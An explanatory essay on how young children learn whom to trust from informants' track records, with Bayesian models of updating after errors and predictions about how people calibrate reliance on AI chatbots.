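# How children learn whom to trust, and what it predicts about reliance on AI

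## Trust, reliance and what one error should change

Selective trust is the tendency to believe some sources more than others, for instance because they have been right more often. Developmental psychologists have studied it in young children for over twenty years. Usually, a child hears speakers name familiar objects correctly or incorrectly, and the researchers then record whom the child believes about something new. Other researchers study how adults treat machines that are sometimes wrong, starting with those in aircraft, ships and factories and now including chatbots. Both groups study how people judge a source once they know something about its record.

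Suppose a user has worked with a chatbot for six weeks, and it has drafted letters, converted recipes and explained a tax form without trouble. Then it gives Sydney, instead of Canberra, as the capital of Australia. How much should the user trust its next answer? The user could make a mistake by abandoning a tool that is nearly always right, or by continuing to copy answers from one that isn't. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) describes older cases of both mistakes. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

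### The terms

An informant is any source that tells someone something, such as a puppet that names a toy for a child, or a chatbot. Testimony is what an informant says, such as a chatbot's statement that the 9:40 train runs on Sundays, as opposed to what the listener has seen directly, such as the train leaving. Philosophers disagree about whether testimony justifies belief by itself or only through perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces this debate. Whichever view is right, a listener who considers the speaker's record is using memory and inference.

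Trust is different from reliance. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that someone or something will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the source says. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, and a student who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its paragraph because a deadline is close. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people sometimes accept advice despite reservations about the system.

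Many philosophers use "trust" to mean more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Annette Baier's view that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. Someone whose alarm clock breaks is disappointed but not betrayed, so they were only relying on it. By that test, it is doubtful that anyone trusts a chatbot. Research on automation uses the thinner notion, which is the one that a record of right and wrong answers can support or undermine. But the philosophers' point that people usually trust someone *to do something*, and seldom to do everything, readily applies to machines too.

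Trust in a source is calibrated when it matches how often the source is right about a given kind of question. If a user expects a chatbot to name capital cities correctly nine times in ten, and it does, the user's trust is calibrated for capitals. The same user may still trust it far too much or too little on tax law. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that varies with how well a system performs each of its functions.

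Discrimination means accepting a source's right answers more often than its wrong ones, as when a user accepts the chatbot's correct recipe conversion but catches its mistake about Sydney. Measuring it requires two rates, which *From Process to Evidence* (2026) sets out for lawyers who use AI tools: how often the person accepts correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. Blanket distrust is a drop in willingness to believe that applies equally to right and wrong answers, or to all AI systems. A user shows it if, after the Sydney mistake, they doubt correct and incorrect recipe conversions equally.

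Counting how often people follow a system cannot distinguish these conditions, because someone who follows it less may be rejecting its errors or rejecting its advice whether or not it is correct. Researchers often use that count anyway. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that studies measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance more strictly, requiring that a person tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

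### Learning from a record

How far should one error move an ideal learner? Suppose that the source has some fixed accuracy on the kind of question at hand, and that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others. The learner starts out with no idea what the accuracy is and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. (Statisticians call this a uniform prior.) If the accuracy is *p*, the chance of seeing a particular run of right and wrong answers is *p* multiplied by itself once for each right answer, times (1 − *p*) once for each wrong one. Bayes' rule weights every possible *p* by that chance. The average of the weighted values is the probability that the next answer will be right, and it comes to

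(right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2)

After four right answers, one error lowers the estimate by twelve percentage points, from 5/6 (0.83) to 5/7 (0.71). After 99 right answers, one error lowers it by only one point, from 100/101 (0.99) to 100/102 (0.98).

A chatbot user may well receive a hundred answers in six weeks, but the formula counts only those the user knows to be right. If the user checked four and accepted the rest unchecked, their record is much closer to four correct answers than to 99, and one error should lower their trust by about twelve points. Researchers face the same constraint. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that assessing calibration directly requires comparing people's trust with independent evidence of how the system performs.

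The uniform prior is only a convenient starting point. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes the standard way to generalise it, expressing the learner's prior belief as a number of imagined past successes and failures. The uniform prior amounts to one of each. The larger the imagined total, the less any real answer moves the estimate. Someone who arrives with 18 imagined successes and two imagined failures starts at 0.90, rises to 0.92 after four right answers, and then falls only to 0.88 after one error.

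It can be fair for trust in a source to fall faster than it rises. When a source has a good record, an error is more surprising than another right answer, so an ideal learner changes their estimate more in response. Under the formula, after four right answers, a fifth would raise the estimate by 0.024, while an error would lower it by 0.119, five times as much. After 99 right answers, an error would lower the estimate a hundred times as much as another right answer would raise it.

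It would be truly unfair to count each error as more than one. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model that allows for this. Each success adds a fixed amount to one tally, each failure adds a possibly different amount to another, and trust is the first tally's share of the total. With both amounts set to one and both tallies starting at one, the model reduces to the formula above. In one of their illustrations, a success adds 20 and a failure adds 50. A person who used those amounts to judge a machine that is right 90% of the time would end up with about 78% trust in it, and more experience would not raise that to 90%.

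A user also has to decide which answers to count together. Over the six weeks, the chatbot's answers were mostly letters and recipes, but its error was in geography. Biswas and colleagues expect a rational user to reset beliefs when moving to a new task, since a system's accuracy can differ a good deal between tasks. A full reset seems too strong, because if the same model produces both kinds of answer, a failure at one is some evidence about the other. How strong that evidence is depends on why the model failed.

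### When a single error should change a great deal

The formula assumes that the source has a fixed accuracy that could take any value, which isn't true of all sources. For example, a machine might be either working and right 99.9% of the time, or broken and right 50% of the time. If the user has good reason to think there is a 95% chance that it works, its expected accuracy before it gives any answers is 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 97%.

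Suppose the machine now makes one error. A working machine errs once in a thousand answers and a broken one errs half the time, so the error is 500 times as likely if the machine is broken. With a prior probability of 0.95 that the machine works, the probability that it works and errs is 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095, and the probability that it is broken and errs is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Given the error, the probability that the machine works is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.025), which is under 4%. The expected accuracy of its next answer falls from about 97% to about 52%.

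Given what this person had reason to believe, they are right to lose nearly all confidence in the machine after one error, though someone who saw only the behaviour might well call it an overreaction. Likewise, whether adults who abandon a forecasting model after seeing it err are making a mistake depends on what they could reasonably have expected of such a model.

A good record can keep one error from lowering the machine's expected accuracy much, but only if the machine's condition stays the same. After ten right answers, the machine is so unlikely to be broken that one error leaves its expected accuracy at almost 99%. The estimate is the same if the error comes first and the machine then correctly answers ten questions to which the user knows the answers. But if the machine had a 1% chance of breaking overnight, one error this morning would lower its expected accuracy to about 58%, even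 if its record was perfect up to yesterday.

AI services do change in this way. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). The following spring, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, the company's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problem to three unrelated product changes, each of which reached a different share of users on its own schedule. For users affected by either episode, months of good answers were partly a record of a system that had since changed.

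The chatbot that placed Australia's capital in Sydney may belong to a class of systems that make scattered errors at a steady rate, or its error may be the first sign of a fault. In the first case, the formula for records applies and the user should barely change their trust in it. In the second, the user should stop and test it. Asking a few more questions with known answers will usually show which it is, and takes only a few minutes.

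### Better than what?

Whether to rely on a source depends on the alternative as well as the source's accuracy. It makes sense to rely on a source that is better than whatever else one would use, even if it makes mistakes. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time is worth following for someone whose own guesses are right 70% of the time, but not for someone with a reference book at hand. Even the machine that is probably broken, at 52%, may be the best source available to a person choosing blindly among ten options. *Understanding Is Key*, which looks at trust in a real-world automation system, makes this point about operators, who may find even unreliable automation better than doing the job by hand. The comparison should also include the consequences of a mistake and the effort of checking.

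In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues define reliance as the share of cases in which a person goes with the AI. They count only cases where the AI's answer differs from the person's own first answer, because when the two match, we can't tell whom the person followed. Their baseline is the better of two policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer. Their benchmark is the best result anyone could reach by choosing case by case with the information available.

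In an invented example, a user answering 100 yes-or-no questions alone would get 60 right, and a chatbot would get 80. Both are right on 50 questions and both are wrong on 10. Only the chatbot is right on 30, and only the user is right on 10. They therefore disagree on 40 questions, and the user's final score depends on whose answer they choose on those.

| What the user does on the 40 disagreements | Expected right answers out of 100 |
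|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 60 |
| Follows the chatbot half the time, at random | 70 |
| Follows the chatbot three times in four, at random | 75 |
| Always follows the chatbot | 80 |
| Follows the chatbot exactly when it is right | 90 |

The perfect chooser in the last row follows the chatbot in 30 of the 40 disagreements. A user who follows it equally often but at random gets 75 answers right, which is worse than always following it. A sensible overall level of reliance therefore helps little if the user can't tell when the chatbot is right. Guo and colleagues separate these two sources of loss. The user who follows the chatbot half the time falls 20 answers short of the perfect chooser. Ten of these are lost by following it too seldom, because even a perfect chooser who could follow it only 20 times would get at most 80 right. The other ten are lost by choosing at random. If seeing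 the mistake about Sydney turns a user who always followed the chatbot into one who follows it in a random half of disagreements, that user will get ten fewer answers right in every hundred.

### Why look at children at all?

Adults' responses to a chatbot's record of accuracy also depend on their own knowledge, their habits and what they have read about AI. The standard experiment with young children removes most of these influences. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes how a child first watches two informants label familiar objects, one always accurately and the other always inaccurately, and then receives new information from both. The child already knows what a ball is and so can tell who is wrong. When the test item is an invented word for an unfamiliar object, the child has no prior answer to rely on. The experimenter sets each informant's record, the child can check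 all of it, and the only alternative to one informant is the other. Few studies of adults using AI come as close to isolating the effect of a known record on belief.

The same features make it risky to carry the results over. A child who hears a speaker call a ball a shoe may reasonably conclude that the speaker is joking or that something is badly wrong with them, not that their English is slightly imperfect. That makes the speaker more like the broken machine than the source with 99 right answers and one slip. The session also lasts only a few minutes, the informant may be a puppet, and a wrong choice has no consequences for the child. Outside the laboratory, people often have no record of a source's accuracy to go on. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* stresses that children routinely meet claims in areas they know little about, and adults ask chatbots questions because they do not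 know the answers.

It is also unclear what children are doing when they decide whom to trust. On one view, they infer a speaker's knowledge and intentions from evidence, which they should be able to do for a machine as well as for a person. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* argues that this view leaves out the interpersonal reasons a speaker gives a listener for trusting them. If children turn away from a bad informant because a person has let them down, we may learn little from the experiments about chatbots, which on Baier's account can only disappoint. One way to find out is to compare people and machines in the same task, as *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy* does by asking children and adults to choose between a teacher and the internet.

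## Preschoolers choosing between an accurate and an inaccurate speaker

In a two-informant task, two informants with different track records disagree, and a child picks one to ask or believe. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, ran this task with three- and four-year-olds, using short films. Two women in differently coloured shirts sit at a table, and a man puts a brush between them and asks each to name it. One calls it a brush, and the other calls it a plate. The experimenter pauses the film, repeats both answers and asks the child for the right name. Children almost always answer correctly, so they can tell which woman is wrong. The women then name three other familiar objects in the same way.

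Next, the man puts down something that preschoolers can't name, such as the plastic flapper from a toilet. The experimenter asks the child which woman they would like to ask about it (the "ask" question). One woman then says the object is a fep and the other says it's a riff, and the child has to say which it is (the "endorse" question). The experimenter also asks which woman was not very good at answering (the "explicit-judgment" question). Because the researchers made up both names, a child who ignored the women's records would choose the more accurate woman about half the time.

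Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, ran one of the first versions of this experiment. Children who could identify the reliable or unreliable speaker in both of two tasks went on to believe the reliable one about new objects. Children who couldn't do so in both tasks chose between the speakers indiscriminately. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, reported three experiments with 119 children. Four-year-olds preferred the accurate speaker to the inaccurate one, but three-year-olds didn't. Three-year-olds did prefer a speaker who knew the names of things to one who admitted not knowing them, so they could be selective about whom to trust but had particular trouble with mistakes.

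### A speaker who makes one mistake

In these early studies, one speaker was always right and the other was always wrong. People are seldom so consistent, so Pasquini and colleagues varied how accurate the speakers were. In their first experiment, 41 children each watched three films, each with a different pair of women. The women's accuracies were 100% and 0%, 100% and 25%, or 75% and 0%. In the second experiment, 57 children watched one film with accuracies of 75% and 0% and another with 75% and 25%. Each woman named four familiar objects, so 75% means one mistake.

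A child could use several simple rules to choose between two such women, and the different accuracies help distinguish these rules. The first four rows of the table show what a child would do under each rule. The last two show how often children actually endorsed the more accurate woman's name for a new object. Where there are two figures, they come from the first and second experiments.

| | 100% and 0% | 100% and 25% | 75% and 0% | 75% and 25% |
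|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust anyone who has ever been right | picks better | guesses | picks better | guesses |
| Avoid anyone who has ever been wrong | picks better | picks better | guesses | guesses |
| Trust anyone always right, avoid anyone always wrong | picks better | picks better | picks better | guesses |
| Compare how often each has been wrong | picks better | picks better | picks better | picks better |
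| Three-year-olds | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Four-year-olds | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.62 |

The most useful comparison is between the two middle columns. In both films, one woman makes three more mistakes than the other, so a child who compares the number of mistakes should find the films equally easy. But the more accurate woman is perfect in only one of them. When she was perfect, three-year-olds endorsed her answers 68% of the time. When she had made one mistake, they endorsed them 50% of the time in the first experiment, the rate expected from guessing. Four-year-olds endorsed them 80% of the time in both cases. Pasquini and colleagues infer that three-year-olds trust a speaker until her first mistake, while four-year-olds keep track of how often each speaker has been wrong. Some children, mostly three-year-olds, objected when asked which woman in the 75% and 0% film was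 "not very good", because they thought the description fit both.

Four-year-olds could have passed the first experiment without comparing error rates, by trusting anyone who is always right and avoiding anyone who is always wrong. Neither rule helps with the film in which one woman was right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Four-year-olds noticed that difference, since their explicit judgments of the two women were right 75% of the time, but they acted on it only weakly. Thirty children made four choices each about whose answer to endorse, and they chose the better woman's in about 74 of the 120 cases, slightly but reliably more than the 60 expected from guessing. They chose to ask her only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance.

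The evidence that three-year-olds stop trusting a speaker after one mistake is also mixed. In the second experiment, the researchers asked children about each woman separately. Three-year-olds who had seen the film in which the women were 75% and 25% accurate called the woman with one mistake "good" about 70% of the time, and the woman with three mistakes about 28% of the time. Four-year-olds gave almost identical ratings. A child who stopped trusting anyone after a single mistake would have rated both women badly. Pasquini and colleagues say they can't explain why three-year-olds' explicit judgments were so good for this film. Perhaps three-year-olds notice that one speaker is better but don't use that knowledge when they choose whom to believe. And because the child has to pick one of the two names, random choices could come from a child who distrusts both women or from one who trusts both.

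It is also unclear what four-year-olds compare. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that children might start each speaker at zero and subtract a point for every mistake, or they might compare the proportion of answers that were wrong. Each speaker in the study named four objects, so both methods give the same ranking. To separate them, the researchers propose comparing a speaker who is right on four objects out of eight with one who is wrong on all four. Both have made four mistakes, so only a child who considers proportions would prefer the first. The difference matters for AI because someone who counts only mistakes would tend to think worst of whatever they use most, and would rank a chatbot with ten mistakes in a thousand answers below one with three mistakes in four.

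Even the four-year-olds are more cautious than an ideal learner. The formula for learning from a record gives an expected accuracy of 0.67 for a woman who was right three times out of four and 0.33 for one who was right once. An ideal learner who wanted the correct name would therefore always choose the more accurate woman, however small her lead. Four-year-olds chose her between 62% and 88% of the time, and more often when her lead was larger.

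### Trust that children bring with them

A child might prefer an accurate speaker because the child has come to trust that speaker, or only because the child has come to distrust the inaccurate one. Corriveau, Meints and Harris (2009), in *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy*, separated these possibilities by adding a neutral speaker, who said things like "Let me look at that" and named nothing. They tested 131 three- and four-year-olds, each with one pair of speakers. Both age groups preferred the neutral speaker to an inaccurate one. Only four-year-olds reliably preferred an accurate speaker to the neutral one, while three-year-olds chose to ask those two equally often.

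Corriveau and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds take accuracy for granted and keep track only of mistakes, while four-year-olds keep track of both accuracy and mistakes. The evidence for this age difference is suggestive, since the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Taking accuracy for granted can be sensible, because adults nearly always name things correctly when they talk to children. If a child starts out as though a speaker had already been right 18 times and wrong twice, four right answers barely raise the expected accuracy of 90%, but four wrong ones lower it to 75%. This child would hardly distinguish an accurate speaker from a neutral one but would clearly avoid an inaccurate one, as the three-year-olds did. Similarly, when an adult assumes that computers get things right, a chatbot's correct answers will do little to raise that person's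 trust, while its mistakes will lower it much more.

The impressions children form last for at least a week. In *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) tested 44 children straight after the film, a day later and a week later, without giving them any new evidence about the speakers' accuracy. Over the week, three-year-olds' endorsements of the accurate speaker fell from 78% to 67%, and four-year-olds' from 80% to 78%. The explicit-judgment questions might have helped children remember who was more accurate, so the researchers ran a second experiment, with 42 children, and asked those questions only at the end. The preference persisted. Children who thought the inaccurate woman was only playing a game on the first day would have had little reason to avoid her a week later.

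### When the speaker is the child's own teacher

All of these speakers were strangers whom the child knew only from film, whereas a person who catches a chatbot in a mistake has often used it for weeks. Corriveau and Harris (2009) describe the nearest equivalent for children in *Choosing your informant*. They showed 61 children, aged three to five, films of a teacher from the child's own preschool or kindergarten and a teacher the child didn't know. At first, children of every age tended to believe their own teacher about new objects. Then one teacher named four familiar objects correctly and the other got all four wrong. The accurate teacher was the familiar one for half of the children.

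| How often children endorsed their own teacher's answers | Before | After she was always right | Before | After she was always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Four-year-olds | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Five-year-olds | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

Three-year-olds' trust in their teacher changed little, whether the teacher had been right or wrong. Four-year-olds became much more trusting of a teacher who had been right. They became less trusting of one who had been wrong, but with only 11 children in that group, the drop was not statistically significant. Five-year-olds lost trust in a teacher who had been wrong and sided with the stranger 85% of the time. The five-year-olds came from a different town than the younger children, so age may not account for all of the difference.

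Three-year-olds noticed their teacher's mistakes, at least briefly. Right after seeing her get everything wrong, they gave correct explicit judgments 67% of the time. A few minutes later, after the questions about new objects, this had dropped to 27%, so most of their judgments favoured the inaccurate teacher. Corriveau and Harris think that children misremember what doesn't fit their existing view of someone. Children were also more likely to excuse their own teacher. In each age group, 40% to 50% said that she had been "just pretending", compared with 20% to 30% for the unfamiliar teacher.

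The five-year-olds may have been right to switch. A teacher who calls a spoon a duck may, like the broken machine, have something wrong with her that day, and the other teacher had just answered everything correctly. Four mistakes should hardly have mattered if the children had learned from their teacher for months and thought her accuracy was fixed. The experiment gives some reason to think that long acquaintance won't keep children trusting a source that makes several obvious mistakes in a row. It doesn't show how they would respond to a single mistake by a familiar source.

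### Larger collections of studies

A great deal of evidence supports children's basic preference for accurate speakers, though any one of these experiments could be a fluke because some groups had only ten or so children. In *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) ran three meta-analyses of 88 experiments from 51 studies. They found a medium-to-large tendency among three- to six-year-olds to trust the more knowledgeable informant. Four-year-olds endorsed knowledgeable informants more often than three-year-olds did.

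Children also tended to trust informants with attractive social qualities, such as belonging to the child's own group, and this effect was also medium to large. When knowledge and social appeal conflicted, three-year-olds showed no preference for the more knowledgeable person, but four- to six-year-olds preferred that person. For example, they consistently sided with a knowledgeable outsider over a less knowledgeable member of their own group. Older children are therefore less likely than younger ones to trust a pleasant source that is wrong.

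Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn From Others*, analysed 63 published papers on word learning, covering 6,525 children, and seemed to reach a different conclusion about age from Tong and colleagues. Older children did better on the ask and explicit-judgment questions, but overall they did no better on the endorse question. The results probably differ because Sobel and Finiasz included studies in which only one informant names the new object, while Tong and colleagues didn't. When two informants gave conflicting names, children under four endorsed the expected informant at close to chance, and older children clearly did better. The improvement around age four therefore seems real, at least when children have to choose between two people who disagree.

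Sobel and Finiasz found no relation between sample size and performance on any of the three questions. This is reassuring, because small studies can exaggerate an effect when researchers are more likely to publish striking results. If that had happened here, the smallest samples should show the best performance. However, an analysis of published papers can't show how many failed experiments were never published.

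A bigger worry is that the child must choose one speaker, and preferring one doesn't necessarily mean disbelieving the other. St. Pierre and colleagues (2025), in *The quest for truth*, dropped the forced choice and had one person tell each child something surprising. Almost every child accepted it at first. Whether the person had a local or a foreign accent made a difference only later, when children tested the claim themselves and said again whether they believed it. Children who hear only one informant often keep believing that person after repeated errors, so choices between two speakers may make children look more sceptical than they are.

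Accuracy does matter outside the two-informant task, though. *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger* (2020) reports a field experiment with 240 children aged three to six. At the child's school, an unfamiliar adult made statements the child knew to be true or false, then invited the child to go somewhere else on the grounds. When the stranger was a woman, children were less willing to go with her if her statements had been false.

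Average results are also a poor guide to how any particular child learns. *Savvy or haphazard?* compares how 176 children did on several different tests of selective learning. Children who did well on one test were mostly no more likely to do well on another. If the tests measured a single skill of judging informants, the scores should have been correlated, so it would be a mistake to sort people into those who have "matured" in this respect and those who haven't.

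### Judging knowledge or following an association

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that simple attention may be enough to make children favour the accurate speaker, without their thinking about what she knows or how reliable she is. When a speaker says "apple" and the child sees a dog, the word doesn't match what the child expects. After a few such mismatches, the child may pay less attention to that speaker and so learn less from her.

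In *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024) recorded where children looked while a reliable and an unreliable speaker used the same invented word, "toma", for two different toys. When the experimenter asked for the toma, 26 of 36 five-year-olds chose the toy that the reliable speaker had named. But they had looked at the two speakers about equally while learning the word, and children who looked more at the reliable speaker were no more likely to choose her toy.

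The experimenter also asked for a "blicket", a word neither speaker had used, and 25 of the 36 children picked the unreliable speaker's toy. They seem to have reasoned that the other toy was the toma, so this one could be the blicket. That is hard to explain if they had merely ignored the unreliable speaker. A defender of Heyes's attention account could reply that looking is an imperfect measure of attention. The account might also fit younger children better, but two-year-olds in the same study showed no selective trust, so their results don't support it either.

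Even if children do judge the speakers, they may do it crudely. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Development of Selective Trust*, argue that children have a quick method and a slow one. With the quick method, children decide which person is better overall and prefer that person for everything. In one experiment the paper describes, children who had seen a strong person and a weak one expected the strong one to know more words. When the same children met a strong person and a knowledgeable one, neither of whom was better overall, they chose the knowledgeable person for questions about words and the strong one for lifting things. Hermes and colleagues take this to be the slow method, in which a child considers what each person is good at.

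In most two-informant tasks, one speaker is plainly better than the other, so the quick method gives the right answer, and success can't show that a child is thinking about knowledge. Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether children understood that people can hold false beliefs. The 18 children who got every question wrong still favoured a speaker who was always right over one who was always wrong. The test was hard, since even four-year-olds scored no better than chance, but this result suggests that a child can avoid an inaccurate speaker without understanding why she is inaccurate.

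This makes the findings easier to apply to machines. A habit of preferring whichever source has been more accurate should carry over to chatbots more easily than reasoning about what a speaker believes, which might lead to completely different choices when the speaker is a chatbot. Three- and four-year-olds do take account of past accuracy in robots and voice assistants, according to *Living in a digital ecology* (2025).

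### The prediction for AI

People who can compare two AI systems and see the mistakes of both should therefore favour the one with the better record. This preference should weaken as the gap between their records narrows.

The film with accuracies of 75% and 0% supports a more specific prediction. An adult who has seen a forecasting program make a few mistakes and a human forecaster make many more should stay with the program, since four-year-olds stay with the better speaker in the same situation. Someone who drops the program because it is no longer perfect is responding less maturely, as three-year-olds seem to. The comparison is fair only if the adult has seen both records. The children always watched both women name the same objects, but an adult who has seen only the program's mistakes may not know that the human forecaster is worse.

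Hermes and colleagues expect adults to fall back on the quick method when they are short of time or attention. If they are right, a hurried user who has found one chatbot better at writing letters would also prefer it for tax questions, even if its record on tax is poor.

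## Children and adults with a single informant who is sometimes wrong

Someone who asks a chatbot how to fill in a tax form usually gets one answer, which they can accept, reject or look elsewhere to replace. Children are mostly in the same position. Ronfard and Lane (2018), in *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant’s ongoing accuracy*, point out that children typically learn from one person at a time, often a parent, teacher or sibling they have known for a long time. A single-informant task likewise has only one speaker, and the child either goes along with what the speaker says or doesn't.

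### When nobody contradicts the speaker

Young children often believe an inaccurate speaker when no one else offers an answer, even if they would avoid that speaker given a choice. Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu ran three experiments with 182 three- and four-year-olds, in which an informant who had already made mistakes named new objects (*In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants*, 2014). Children systematically accepted the names when this informant was alone. When a neutral informant also offered names, children preferred those, so they hadn't forgotten the mistakes.

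When the neutral informant was available to ask but didn't volunteer information, children accepted the inaccurate informant's answer instead of asking. An adult does much the same by copying a doubtful answer from a chatbot instead of checking a reference book within reach.

Part of the reason may be that a child who rejects the only name they are given has nothing to call the object, while accepting a wrong name has no bad consequences. Children may also go along with a claim they don't believe. In the study by St. Pierre and colleagues, some children tested an adult's surprising claim and found it was false, but 29% of them still endorsed it if the adult had a local accent, and 43% did if the accent was foreign.

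Three-year-olds will believe a lone speaker even when doing so loses them a sticker. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (Jaswal, Croft and colleagues, 2010), an adult hid a sticker under one of two cups and told the child that it was under the other. Children could keep any sticker they found. Of the 16 children who were told the wrong cup, nine found no stickers in eight rounds, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They’re Told*. Other children saw the adult silently put an arrow on the empty cup, and they soon learned to look under the other one. Three-year-olds can therefore learn from repeated errors, but they find it much harder when the errors are spoken.

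Older children are less likely than younger ones to trust an adult who has said something false. In *Dealing with conflicting information* (2010), children watched an adult hide a toy and then heard the adult say it was somewhere else. Most three-year-olds believed the adult, while four- and five-year-olds relied on what they had seen. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* reports a similar change with age in whether children would leave their classroom with an unfamiliar woman. Among three- and four-year-olds, 69% left with her if she had given accurate information and 57% if she hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Among five- and six-year-olds, 47% left with the accurate woman and only one child left with the inaccurate one.

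### One false claim in four rounds

Ronfard and Lane studied how trust changes from one answer to the next by showing 120 children aged four to seven a film of a woman called Tracy, who looked into two cups and said which one held a sticker. The experimenter had already told the children that they could choose the cup Tracy named or the other one. After each choice, the children saw what was in both cups, so they always learned whether Tracy was right. She was wrong in only one of the four rounds, which was the first, second or third depending on the child's group. Half the children also heard her apologise, but this didn't affect how often they chose the cup she named.

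The table gives the share of children who chose Tracy's cup, calculated from the odds that Ronfard and Lane report. The first-round figure combines all three groups, and the 79% combines the two groups that had seen one right answer.

| When Tracy was wrong | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 68% | 26% | 46% | 67% |
| Round 2 | 68% | 79% | 51% | 69% |
| Round 3 | 68% | 79% | 90% | 86% |

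Children were least likely to follow Tracy after a mistake in the first round. Only 26% followed her in the next round, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so most of them seem to have expected her to be wrong again. When the mistake came after one right answer, 51% followed her in the next round. A mistake after two right answers had little effect. Of 42 children, 38 chose her cup in the round when she was wrong, and 36 chose it in the next round.

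Trust also recovered after right answers. In the group that saw Tracy fail at the start, it rose from 26% to 46% after one right answer and to 67% after two, about where it began. By the final round, all the children had seen her be right twice and wrong once, and Ronfard and Lane found no robust evidence that the order mattered. With only about 40 children in each group, though, they could have missed a moderate effect.

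Pasquini and colleagues left open whether children count a speaker's mistakes or consider what proportion of her answers were wrong, and these results help to answer that question. A child who only counted mistakes would trust Tracy equally after any single mistake, however many right answers she had also given. A child who only considered the proportion would trust her equally after zero, one or two right answers with no mistakes, but trust rose from 68% to 79% to 90%. Children seem to use both right and wrong answers, as the formula for learning from a record does.

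But the children started with little confidence in their first impression. A learner using that formula would drop from 68% to 26% trust after one error only if their prior counted for less than one real answer. If a child's prior had been equivalent to 18 right answers and two wrong ones, trust would have dropped only from 90% to 86%. Children may expect tricks in a hiding game, and the experimenter had just told them that they didn't have to choose Tracy's cup.

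It is also unusually easy to stop trusting Tracy, because there are only two cups. If the sticker isn't in the cup she indicates, it must be in the other one, so an informant who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right. By contrast, someone who rejects a chatbot's answer about a tax form still doesn't know what to write.

### Two hundred rounds of advice

A chatbot user may see hundreds of answers, some right and some wrong. Plate, Shutts and colleagues (2021), in *Testimony Bias Lingers Across Development Under Uncertainty*, asked 102 children aged four to nine to each make 200 searches for coins behind eight rocks. Before each choice, a hand on the screen pointed to the rock suggested by an adult the child had just met. This adviser was right 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, depending on the child's group. One rock hid the coin 70% of the time, so a child with a poor adviser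 could do well by ignoring the advice and always choosing that rock.

Children followed the best adviser 92% of the time and the worst one 21% of the time. For the adviser who was right half the time, the figure was 65%, and it didn't fall as the game went on.

In a second experiment, 89 other children saw a patch of pixels instead of a hand. The experimenter told them that the shapes came from the computer and admitted not being sure why they appeared. When the shapes had the same 50% record, children followed them only 52% of the time. Children trusted a person with a mixed record more than an unexplained signal with the same record, although they noticed when either was nearly always wrong. A chatbot answers questions in sentences, so users may treat it more like the person than the signal.

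In a third experiment, with 129 children, the adviser's accuracy changed without warning halfway through, from 90% to 10% or the reverse. Most children adjusted. Among those whose adviser improved, 80% came to make choices consistent with following the advice, even though it had been wrong in 90 of the first 100 rounds.

### Why adults were slower to leave

Ronfard and Lane (2019), in *Children's and adults' epistemic trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, gave a longer version of the sticker game to 66 children aged four to seven and 62 adults, who played online for five cents a sticker. Tracy was wrong in all six rounds. Children and adults followed her about equally often at first. Children followed her less often than chance after one error, but adults were still at chance after two errors and fell below it only after the third.

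The odds of following Tracy are the number of people who follow Tracy for each one who doesn't. In the researchers' model, one error cut children's odds to 7% of their starting value. Adults' odds fell to 44% after one error, 25% after two and 8% after three, so adults took about three errors to lose as much trust as children lost after one.

Ronfard and Lane hadn't expected this. They suggest that adults have more experience of other people and so expect even a poor informant to be right sometimes. If so, older children might be slower to lose trust than younger ones, but the two age groups of children in this study didn't differ. Plate and colleagues found that the weight children gave to mixed advice fell between the ages of four and nine. The change could still come in adolescence, which neither study covered.

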